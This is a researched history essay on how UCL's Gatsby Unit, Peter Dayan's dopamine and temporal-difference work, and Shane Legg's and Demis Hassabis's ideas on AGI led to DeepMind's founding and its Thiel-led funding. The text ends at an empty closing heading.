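# How the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London led to the founding of DeepMind

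## What was the Gatsby Unit, and how did Hassabis and Legg come to work there?

The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit is a small research department of University College London (UCL) where theorists study how brains and machines learn. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met there in 2009, when both were postdoctoral researchers. In 2010 they and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can.

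### Sainsbury's money, Hinton's unit

UCL opened the unit to study the brain, not to build such a machine. Its field, computational neuroscience, uses mathematical models to study what the brain computes and how, and American universities dominated it in the late 1990s. In January 1998, *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* (Hinde, 1998) reported that the Gatsby Foundation, David Sainsbury's charity, would give £10 million for a British centre. UCL had already recruited four researchers: Geoffrey Hinton from Toronto, who would head it, Peter Dayan from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zoubin Ghahramani, also from Toronto, and Zhaoping Li from Hong Kong. The unit opened that July. *Hopfield, Hinton, and Hassabis* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2024) notes that John Hopfield, whose neural networks of the 1980s drew on physics, sat on its founding advisory board.

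The gift was unusual in funding ten years of basic research without requiring promises of quick applications. Helen Hague, who interviewed Hinton in the week of the launch, lists both the money and that freedom as what drew him back to Britain. He had left in 1982 because he saw almost no chance there of simply studying how the brain computes, and he told her that "you had to pretend to be doing something else."

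The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, the unit's funder, says on its web page *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* that the original aim was to produce models of the brain that are "neurobiologically realistic and computationally sound". Hinton, the founding director, leaned more towards machines. He wanted a learning algorithm that could take in raw data, such as images, work out a model of the world without a teacher, and still run at a reasonable speed as the network grew. He said the algorithms of the day would need millions of years to learn what a child learns in its first year. He also thought very intelligent artificial beings were highly likely, but "hundreds of years" off.

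Hinton returned to Toronto in 2001. Dayan ran the unit from 2002 to 2017, according to the Max Planck Society's *Curriculum Vitae*, so he was director when Hassabis and Legg were there. In *Gatsby Unit research positions*, a job notice sent to a machine learning mailing list, Dayan (2001) listed the unit's interests, including populations of neurons, the control of movement, learning without a teacher, and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He added that members also worked on machine learning in general, and he asked applicants for a strong analytical background and a keen interest in neuroscience. Most universities at the time housed these subjects in separate departments.

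The unit was also so small that two postdocs interested in AGI would probably have met. When it opened, Times Higher Education reported that it would employ 100 scientists, but it never came close to that number. A 2005 directory entry, neuroinf.pl's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, lists 26 people: four faculty members, seven postdoctoral researchers, twelve research students and three support staff. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* gives a later count of about 35. The number in 2009 was probably between the two. Everyone worked in Alexandra House, at 17 Queen Square in central London, until the unit moved to a new building in 2015. The unit also ran a seminar series and a visitor programme that brought in outside researchers.

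### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dayan had helped give anyone who hoped to build AGI in the 2000s an especially good reason to take neuroscience seriously. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) argued that certain brain cells send the same signal that a well-known machine learning algorithm computes.

The cells are dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which Wolfram Schultz had recorded one at a time in alert monkeys. In one task a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of juice followed. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice, which was now expected. If the juice did not arrive, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment it was due. A cell that simply registered pleasant events would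 have kept firing at the juice.

The algorithm is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the early 1980s. It is a form of reinforcement learning that corrects each prediction of future reward by the prediction made a moment later. The learner gives every situation, or state, a value V: the total reward it expects from there on, with later rewards counting for less. When it moves from a state s to the next state s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it computes an error:

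δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The first two terms together give a better-informed estimate than the last term, which is the old estimate, because they include what has just happened. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the learner raises V(s) by a fraction of δ. If δ is negative, it lowers V(s). The learner can therefore correct its predictions at every step, without waiting for the final outcome and then working out which earlier prediction was wrong.

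A small example shows how the error moves. A light comes on, and after a pause, juice worth 1 arrives. γ is 1, all values start at 0, and each update moves a value by half the error. Nothing predicts the light, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0.

On the first trial, the light and the pause produce no error because every value is 0. At the juice, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to pause produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. The error at the juice is now 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time, because the learner moves from a state worth 0 to one worth 0.25.

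| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The first row and the last two match the three patterns in Schultz's recordings: a burst at unexpected juice, a burst at the light with no response to the juice, and a dip when the juice doesn't come. Schultz and colleagues simulated a fuller version, with the reward 20 time steps after the cue, and got the same shift.

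The rule also explains an older puzzle about animals, which psychologists call blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it will learn nothing about a sound later added to the light, even though food follows both. On the temporal-difference account, the light already fully predicts the food, so the food produces no prediction error from which the rat could learn about the sound.

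Sutton and Barto had taken their inspiration from animal learning, but their algorithm had since found practical uses, including playing backgammon at a master level. Finding its error signal in a monkey's midbrain suggested that brains and learning machines might share at least one general-purpose method. If they did, the brain might be a good place for engineers to look for others, though the 1997 paper doesn't prove that.

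The paper reports that only 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved in this way. The model also requires the brain to track how long ago the light came on, and the paper concedes that virtually nothing was known about how it does so. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) counts the basic result among the most replicated in neuroscience, but also collects findings that the simple rule can't explain, such as dopamine's role in learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the theory considerably or to drop it. Most of these findings came after 2010, so the theory seemed to fit the evidence better in 2009 than it does now.

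The discovery also predated the Gatsby. Dayan was at MIT when the paper came out, a year before the unit existed. Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the paper's 1996 forerunner was rejected seven times before it was published. A newcomer to the Gatsby in 2009 could work with Dayan and a group that routinely moved between studying algorithms and studying neurons.

### Hassabis: games, then amnesia

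Hassabis worked in the video games industry before he came to the unit. Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis* lists him as starting in 1993 at Bullfrog Productions, where at 17 he co-created *Theme Park*, a game in which players run an amusement park full of simulated visitors. It sold millions of copies. He took a degree in computer science at Cambridge between 1994 and 1997, worked as lead AI programmer on *Black & White* at Lionhead Studios, and in 1998 founded his own games company, Elixir Studios, which grew to 60 people. In 2005 he sold its rights and technology, closed it and went back to university.

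According to the Academy of Achievement, Hassabis chose to study the brain for what it might teach him about artificial intelligence. That account dates from later, but the rest of his career makes it plausible. From 2005 to 2009 he did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at UCL's Institute of Neurology. His supervisor was Eleanor Maguire, an authority on memory and on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events.

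Hassabis made his name as a scientist early in his doctorate. Researchers already knew that damage to the hippocampus destroys memory of the past. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked whether it also damages imagination. They gave five amnesic patients and ten matched healthy people short prompts, such as a beach, a pub or a castle, and asked them to describe a new scene as though they were standing in it. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged about 28 and the others about 45. The patients could name things that belonged in the scene, but their descriptions lacked spatial coherence. Several said they saw separate images rather than a whole scene. Giving one patient relevant pictures, sounds and smells didn't improve his descriptions, which suggests that he wasn't simply failing to recall what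 such scenes contain.

The study had only five patients, and one of them did as well as the healthy volunteers, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left him out. They concluded that the hippocampus may supply the spatial setting into which the details of a scene fit, whether the scene is remembered or invented. The journal *Science* named the research one of its ten breakthroughs of 2007. Hassabis's work with patients and questionnaires was very different from the mathematical study of reward.

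Hassabis joined the Gatsby only after his doctorate. He won a Sir Henry Wellcome postdoctoral fellowship, which Academia Europaea lists as a joint post at UCL, MIT and Harvard for 2009 and 2010. A seminar biography from UCL ELLIS (2014) instead puts a visit to MIT and Harvard first and the fellowship at the Gatsby afterwards. The two accounts are hard to reconcile exactly, but in both he came to the unit as a research fellow.

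Maguire, who worked at the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging, supervised Hassabis's doctorate, but many accounts get this wrong. One online profile, *Demis Hassabis*, says he entered the Gatsby in 2005 for a doctorate under Dayan. The mistake is understandable because the Institute of Neurology and the Gatsby were both part of UCL and both in Queen Square. Cashin-Garbutt, writing for the centre that now houses the unit, also calls him a Gatsby alumnus, which sounds like a former student. The error makes his stay at the Gatsby before DeepMind seem about five years long, when it lasted a year or so and was shared with two American universities.

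### Legg: software, then the theory of ideal agents

Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American artificial intelligence (AI) companies. One of them was Webmind, AI researcher Ben Goertzel's start-up. Legg and Goertzel later helped bring the term AGI into use. In 2003 Legg returned to academia for a doctorate with Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute just outside Lugano in Switzerland.

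Hutter's research was much more abstract than the experiments with monkeys and juice. He had devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that acts as well as any agent could in an unknown world. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, so real systems can only approximate this ideal. Legg worked on what such an ideal implies and on how intelligence should be defined. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 existing definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, and went on to propose a formal measure of their own.

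The university accepted Legg's thesis on 17 June 2008. Its title, *Machine Super Intelligence*, leaves little doubt that he had AGI in mind before he worked at the Gatsby. The thesis won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was named after the supposed point at which machines that improve themselves set off very rapid change. The Swiss National Science Foundation also gave Legg a postdoctoral grant, and he moved to London after researching finance for a while in Lugano.

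AIXI is a reinforcement learner, designed to collect as much reward as it can over time in a world it has to learn about as it goes. It lacked a finite method for doing this, and Dayan's group studied how animals manage something similar with finite brains, so Legg's move to the group's unit made some sense. By October 2009 he was a postdoctoral research associate there. *Machine super intelligence*, a notice Wood (2009) posted online for a public talk Legg was about to give, covers topics from Hutter's theory to whether the brain can teach us anything useful for building an AI.

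## What did Legg and Hassabis think about AGI in 2009 and 2010?

When Legg joined the Gatsby, he already had a mathematical definition of intelligence and had predicted that machines would reach roughly human level in 2025, but he didn't know how to build one. In his blog and public talks from 2009 and 2010, he looked to neuroscience for help. Hassabis published less about AGI at the time, but he set out his own plan in an interview and a conference talk in August 2010.

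### Legg's formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter based their definition of intelligence on what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. These all described an individual trying to succeed at something in surroundings it doesn't fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed this to an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of the phrase mathematically.

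They borrowed the setting from reinforcement learning. An agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The environment might be a maze, a game of chess or a bet on tossed coins. Its rules fix what earns reward, so they also fix the goal. The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Here μ is one environment, and Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

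V(μ,π) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. They could have used a discount instead, like the γ in temporal-difference learning, but any fixed γ limits how far ahead the agent plans. With γ at 0.95, it plans only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require planning further.

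K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for most of the score.

A specialist machine that scores a perfect 1 in an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, and 0 everywhere else, has a universal intelligence of about one millionth. A mediocre learner that scores only 0.1 in a 5-bit environment gets about 0.003 from that environment alone, over three thousand times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

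Better memory and planning raise the score further. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where an agent can either rest at the bottom for a tiny reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. A program that considers only the next reward will nearly always stay at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb. They weren't sure how well people would do on their scale, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

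Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that when several explanations fit the data, one should prefer the simplest. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that make the simpler guess.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. K also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, which should be small for any reasonable choice. But ten extra bits cut an environment's weight about a thousandfold, so the choice of language could still change which of two agents scores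 higher.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible score. This is expected, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from AIXI's equations, and both use the same weight, 2^(−K(μ)), to favor shorter programs. Hutter had separately proved that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

Like AIXI, Υ cannot be computed, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore called it a definition rather than a practical test. Legg kept trying to turn it into a test after DeepMind began. Legg and Veness (2011) proposed a way to estimate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where Legg gave his affiliation as DeepMind Technologies. They thought that without a precise definition, researchers could not reliably measure progress towards general intelligence.

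In principle, Legg could use the formula to compare the intelligence of two machines, but it was almost no help in building either.

### What a year of neuroscience changed

In December 2009 Legg published his yearly review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He wrote that he had encountered far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and that it had helped clarify his thinking about AI. In the comments he recommended papers by "my current supervisor Peter Dayan", especially those on dopamine and temporal-difference learning. He also mentioned that he had recently given a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit.

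Legg's argument began with computing power. For the Gatsby talk he had plotted the speeds of the world's fastest computers over 50 years, and he expected the growth to continue, to about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 on the standard ranking, did so in 2022, two years later than he expected. Legg concluded that a lack of computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

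Legg thought neuroscientists were uncovering "a fairly sensible looking AGI design" in the brain. They understood reinforcement learning best, and he took the brain's version to be essentially temporal-difference learning. They hadn't settled which variant of the algorithm the brain uses, though he expected an answer within a year or two. There was also evidence that the brain switches between relying on the values it has learned for actions and using an internal model of the world to work out what an action would lead to. When Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand the whole system within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

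Legg argued in a comment that each piece of evidence like this narrows the range of designs an engineer has to search. Many people had told him over the years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. But the brain is a working general intelligence that uses reinforcement learning, so at least one workable design includes it.

That's a reasonable way to choose where to look, but rats and monkeys also have dopamine neurons, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain what people can do that those animals can't. The brain's example also doesn't settle whether a machine could reach general intelligence another way.

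Legg knew that a large part was missing, and he called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". He expected neuroscientists to have much better maps of its wiring soon, but he didn't think these would be very enlightening without a theory of what the wiring does. He suspected that people who studied the cortex wouldn't be much use to people building AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning researchers would develop methods powerful enough to do the cortex's job before neuroscientists worked out how it functions, and he thought they would do so within ten years. One of his candidates was deep belief networks, which are neural networks with many layers that learn largely without labelled examples.

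He was broadly right about this. Deep neural networks transformed image recognition, speech recognition and translation during the 2010s, and the people who built them relied very little on new discoveries about the cortex. Deep belief networks, however, soon fell out of favour.

The post is good evidence that the Gatsby had a real but limited influence on Legg. His year with Dayan's group gave him a more specific idea of how AGI might happen, but didn't change the date he thought most likely. By his own account, he had been predicting for ten years, since before he started his doctorate, that AGI would arrive around 2025.

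Legg told one commenter that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and didn't mention AGI in their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". But he blogged about AGI under his own name and gave a talk on the singularity at his workplace. He didn't record how his colleagues reacted, but some may have been sympathetic, since someone had suggested that he write a paper with Gatsby neuroscientists on what AGI designers could learn from the brain. He said he was too busy to write it.

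### The forecast, then and now

In the same post Legg tried to make his forecast more precise by assigning a probability to each period. The most likely year was still 2025. The mean was later, at 2028, because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman objected to that last figure. He argued that if other people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience would give very different dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be 90 per cent confident in such a narrow range. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about what it meant for AGI and thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that they were quite likely a biased sample.

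Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone with strong expertise in both fields who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that Tenenbaum approached the problem from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much with AGI. He found that field "almost like philosophy rather than science", though he admitted he hadn't had much exposure to it.

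Shulman's argument was stronger. Legg's reply explains why he trusted his own date, but people who choose to study AGI, neuroscience and computing trends together are likely to be those who already expect AGI soon. In 2011 Legg himself seems to have thought a late arrival much more likely than his 2009 range implied, since he told an interviewer that there was a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. At the end of that year he nevertheless repeated his mode of 2025 and mean of 2028.

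The forecast has held up better than this criticism might suggest. In December 2025, on a podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. To test for minimal AGI, he would first give a system a broad set of ordinary human tasks. If it passed them all, teams with full access to the system would spend months looking for a weakness.

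The year 2028 was the average of Legg's distribution in 2009, and now it is his median, the year by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the median usually falls a little before the average, so his average has moved later by perhaps a year over sixteen years.

The year Legg thought most likely has passed, but his 2009 range does not end for another ten years. In September 2026 he said it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis now gives a similar date. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects AGI in two to three years.

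### The Halloween scenario

Legg meant his "let's hope" seriously. Two months earlier, on 31 October 2009, he had ended a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College, a short walk from the Gatsby, with a warning. Wood (2009) described the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

Much of it concerned what machines could already do. Legg presented MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI on an ordinary computer. It had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and a simple version of Pac-Man without any built-in strategy for them. Its developers were now teaching it draughts and planned to move on to chess. These games were very easy even by the AI standards of the time, but a single general program had learned them all.

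On the last of his 43 slides Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers would commonly perform 10^15 calculations per second.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks.
- Neuroscientists would understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well.

Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results, and their backers would let them use the largest supercomputers, about a thousand times faster than the desktops. An algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop might suddenly go far beyond that level on a supercomputer, with unpredictable consequences.

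Legg thought AGI would be dangerous because he did not expect a practical theory of "Friendly AI" to exist by then. This meant a method of designing AI that would stay safe for humanity however intelligent it became. Legg observed that even the people working on such a theory didn't expect to make significant progress in time.

Wood thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI to safety, because independent groups were working in many countries. Simply hoping that AGI would take longer seemed reckless to him. That August, in *Funding safe AGI*, Legg had instead proposed a parent organisation that would back several promising teams.

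Others shared Legg's worry. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the organisers of a survey at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for AGI researchers, asked how likely harm would be if the first AGI able to pass as human in conversation came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company. But Legg had publicly described AGI as a serious danger about a year before he co-founded DeepMind.

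Legg made the more hopeful half of his case again in a seminar at Oxford on 10 March 2010. According to the abstract in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), he would briefly introduce what neuroscientists had learned in the past 20 years and argue that this "provides useful design insights" for AGI. Hassabis made a very similar argument five months later.

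### Hassabis: the brain's software

Hassabis gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" on 14 August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where he also hoped to meet Peter Thiel, who funded the summit. The fullest account is Hodson's 2019 magazine article, *DeepMind and Google*. Although it was written nine years later, it agrees on the main points with an interview Hassabis gave just before the talk, which The Kurzweil Library published on 12 August in *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010).

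According to Hodson, Hassabis described two existing approaches and rejected both. In the first, symbolic AI, programmers try to write down all the rules a thinking system needs. Researchers had tried this in the 1980s and 1990s without getting the results they wanted, and Hassabis believed the brain's workings were too subtle to capture that way.

The second approach is to reproduce the brain's physical networks in a computer. Hassabis had in mind large projects such as Blue Brain in Switzerland. He compared the size of this task to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought it focused on the wrong level, like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by studying a computer's transistors. In the interview, he said that AGI was "at least 50 years away" by that method.

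Hassabis proposed an approach in between, in which researchers would find out which algorithms the brain uses and then write their own versions for silicon, which might work quite differently in detail. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) later put this more formally, using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between a system's goal, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Hassabis wanted to learn from the first two and was content to ignore most of the third.

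His main example in the talk was replay. He said recent studies showed that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and that AI researchers should build systems that do the same. Hodson points out that DeepMind's later programs also learned by replaying their experiences.

In the interview, Hassabis concentrated on the lack of a good algorithm for forming abstract ideas, such as what a city is, from perceptual information, such as the sight of some buildings. He said that he and others at UCL were studying this problem with methods ranging from brain scans to recordings of single cells, and planned to put the algorithms they found into an AGI system. He named HMAX, an object-recognition system that Tomaso Poggio had developed at MIT, as a model of brain-inspired work.

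These examples suggest that the Gatsby was only one of several influences on Hassabis. Replay is a topic in memory research, related to his doctoral work on the hippocampus, and HMAX came from one of the American universities that shared his fellowship. He also told the interviewer that he decided in 2005 to move from games to AGI, and that he took up neuroscience because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He said this before DeepMind was officially a company, so it supports the later accounts of why he went back to university.

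The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a more basic doubt about the approach. He and Hassabis each wrote a short piece for *Nature* in 2012. Hassabis again urged researchers to model the brain's algorithms. In *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, Brooks pointed out that scientists now describe the brain in terms taken from computers, so engineers who copy the brain may just be copying their own ideas. The dopamine research fits either view, since Sutton and Barto had devised their algorithm before anyone noticed that it resembled the behavior of dopamine cells.

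### Where they agreed and where they didn't

Legg and Hassabis agreed about most of this. Both wanted to use the brain's methods without copying its biological detail, and neither expected much from wiring diagrams alone. They also seem to have seen the same gap. The step from perception to concepts that Hassabis described as missing is much of what Legg meant when he said that AGI needed something to do the job of the cortex.

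They disagreed about which field would fill the gap. Hassabis expected neuroscience to supply the algorithm, and was using scanners and electrodes to look for it. Legg thought neuroscientists wouldn't help much with the cortex for years, and that machine learning would probably produce a substitute first. He also had a low opinion of cognitive science, which is closely related to the field of Hassabis's doctorate.

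Legg was also much more willing than Hassabis to discuss when AGI might arrive and its dangers. In the published interview, Hassabis gave a timescale only for the method he rejected, and he didn't discuss safety.

Legg and Hassabis had different subjects even at the Summit, where they both spoke. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* lists Hassabis's talk under another title, "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI", and Legg's as "Universal measures of intelligence". Hassabis explained how they might build an intelligent machine, while Legg, after more than a year among neuroscientists, had returned to the question of how to measure one.

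## How did the plan become a company, and who paid for it?

Legg and Hassabis turned their ideas about AGI into a funded company in about eighteen months. In August 2009, Legg blogged about how to fund AGI research, and by the end of February 2011, DeepMind had a venture capitalist on its board. Most of the first money came from Founders Fund, the investment firm of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel.

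### Legg's plan for many teams

In "Funding safe AGI", Legg proposed an alternative to the Singularity Institute's approach. His impression from the outside was that the institute considered AGI extremely dangerous to build, and believed that only a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct design had any hope of producing something safe. Legg objected that this meant "betting on one horse", and thought it would almost certainly fail.

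Legg instead proposed "a kind of AGI VC company". Venture capital (VC) firms buy stakes in many young companies in the hope that a few will succeed. Legg's parent organisation would back several promising teams and replace any that made no progress with teams that had new ideas. People would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

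The last step is the weak point because it depends on serious progress leaving enough time for the safety work. If AI improved as suddenly as Legg feared in his Halloween talk two months later, the parent organisation might have very little time.

DeepMind kept only part of this plan. It relied on private investors, and its founders started without waiting for a provably safe design. But it was a single company, not a parent organisation with several teams, so its shareholders depended on one team's success. A lack of money may explain the change. A parent organisation needs enough to support several teams and lose most of what it spends, while DeepMind's founders first raised about £2 million, which would hardly have paid for more than one team.

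Hassabis and Legg started a company rather than a university research group. They were postdocs on temporary funding, in a field that many researchers were afraid to name in their papers. To win a large grant, they would have had to convince a committee of other academics, whereas a company needed only one or two rich people who liked the idea. Legg also wanted to drop teams that stalled, which is routine for investors but rare at universities.

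Hassabis already knew how to run a company from his years at Elixir. He has since described DeepMind as an attempt to combine the best of academic research with the best of a start-up.

### Suleyman, the founder from outside the Gatsby

Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was not a neuroscientist or a programmer, and never held a post at the Gatsby. He knew Hassabis through family. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article drawn from a biography of Hassabis and a documentary, describes him as a friend of Hassabis's younger brother who often ate and slept at the family's home. Suleyman's parents had separated, and for a time he had nowhere to live.

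Suleyman studied philosophy and theology at Oxford but left without a degree. He then helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, worked for the Mayor of London, and went into conflict resolution. He was 26 when DeepMind began, eight years younger than Hassabis and about ten years younger than Legg.

According to Huxiu, Suleyman mainly handled business and applying the technology. Millicosm's *Book Review*, which covers the same biography, contrasts Legg, who talked about radically longer lives, and Hassabis, who dreamed of working out how proteins fold, with Suleyman, who talked to nurses and found that they needed better pagers. The pager example comes from DeepMind's later work with hospitals, but it fits his earlier career. Millicosm also thinks that Suleyman never really believed in superintelligence, so he may have joined for what AI could do for society along the way.

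The biography *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) seems to be the source of a popular story that Hassabis recruited Suleyman over a game of poker. A summary of the book on tianpan.co (2026) mentions this "poker-game pitch" and adds that Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours. The story may therefore be Hassabis's own account, given about sixteen years later. Hassabis had known Suleyman since Suleyman was a boy, so the pitch was probably only part of how he persuaded him.

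### The route to Thiel

Hassabis and Legg needed an investor willing to fund a company with no product, whose goal most researchers thought was far off. They settled on Thiel, who funded the Singularity Summit. Hassabis later said they spent about a year trying to get invited to speak there.

Legg had the better contacts, since he already knew people in the Singularity Institute's circle. According to Millicosm, he introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and main theorist of Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Legg had publicly criticised the institute's strategy only a year earlier. None of these contacts came from the Gatsby, as Legg had moved in those circles before he arrived in London.

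Hassabis later described approaching Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. He expected other guests to be pitching companies, and he knew Thiel had been a strong chess player, so he talked about chess instead. He suggested that the game had lasted because a bishop and a knight are worth about the same but move completely differently. Thiel was interested enough to invite Hassabis and Legg back the next day, when they explained their plan for a company.

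Thiel's main objection was to London. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* quotes Hassabis as saying that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast. Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, whose power he considered "sort of mythical", but the founders persuaded him to let it stay in London.

Thiel may not have shared their belief in AGI, which was an unpopular bet in 2010. Huxiu suggests that he was more attracted by a bet that hardly anyone else would make, and compares it to his investment in the rocket company SpaceX.

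### How much Thiel paid, and for what

Hodson's magazine article says that the founders first raised about £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from Thiel. The remaining £600,000 or so came from other investors. Huxiu says that Thiel paid $2.3 million for nearly half the company. That is also roughly £1.4 million, because a pound was worth about $1.60 at the time.

The shares belonged to Founders Fund rather than to Thiel personally. Pulse used a company return to work out who owned DeepMind when Google bought it in January 2014. The table below adds percentages and approximate values, assuming that Google paid $600 million, though reports of the price vary.

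| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $233 million |

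The three founders together held about 31 per cent, slightly more than Thiel's fund. Pulse reports that the fund owned more than all three founders, but that's true only of each founder separately. Hassabis owned more than twice as much as Suleyman and Legg combined, and Suleyman owned a little more than Legg.

On a rough calculation from these figures, "nearly half" may be a little high for Thiel's first stake. Suppose that the founders and the fund kept their original shares and never acquired more, and that the other first investors paid the same price per share as Thiel. If £1.4 million bought 4.49 million shares, the others' £600,000 bought about 1.92 million. With the founders' 5.04 million, that makes about 11.45 million shares, of which the fund held 39 per cent. But if the founders received some of their shares later, Thiel's first stake would have been larger.

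On the same assumptions, Founders Fund paid about 51 cents a share and sold at about $36.60, roughly 70 times as much.

It is less clear who the smaller first investors were. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was not among them. An online post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, gave the impression that he was, but Tallinn replied that he had missed the first round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

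### When did DeepMind begin?

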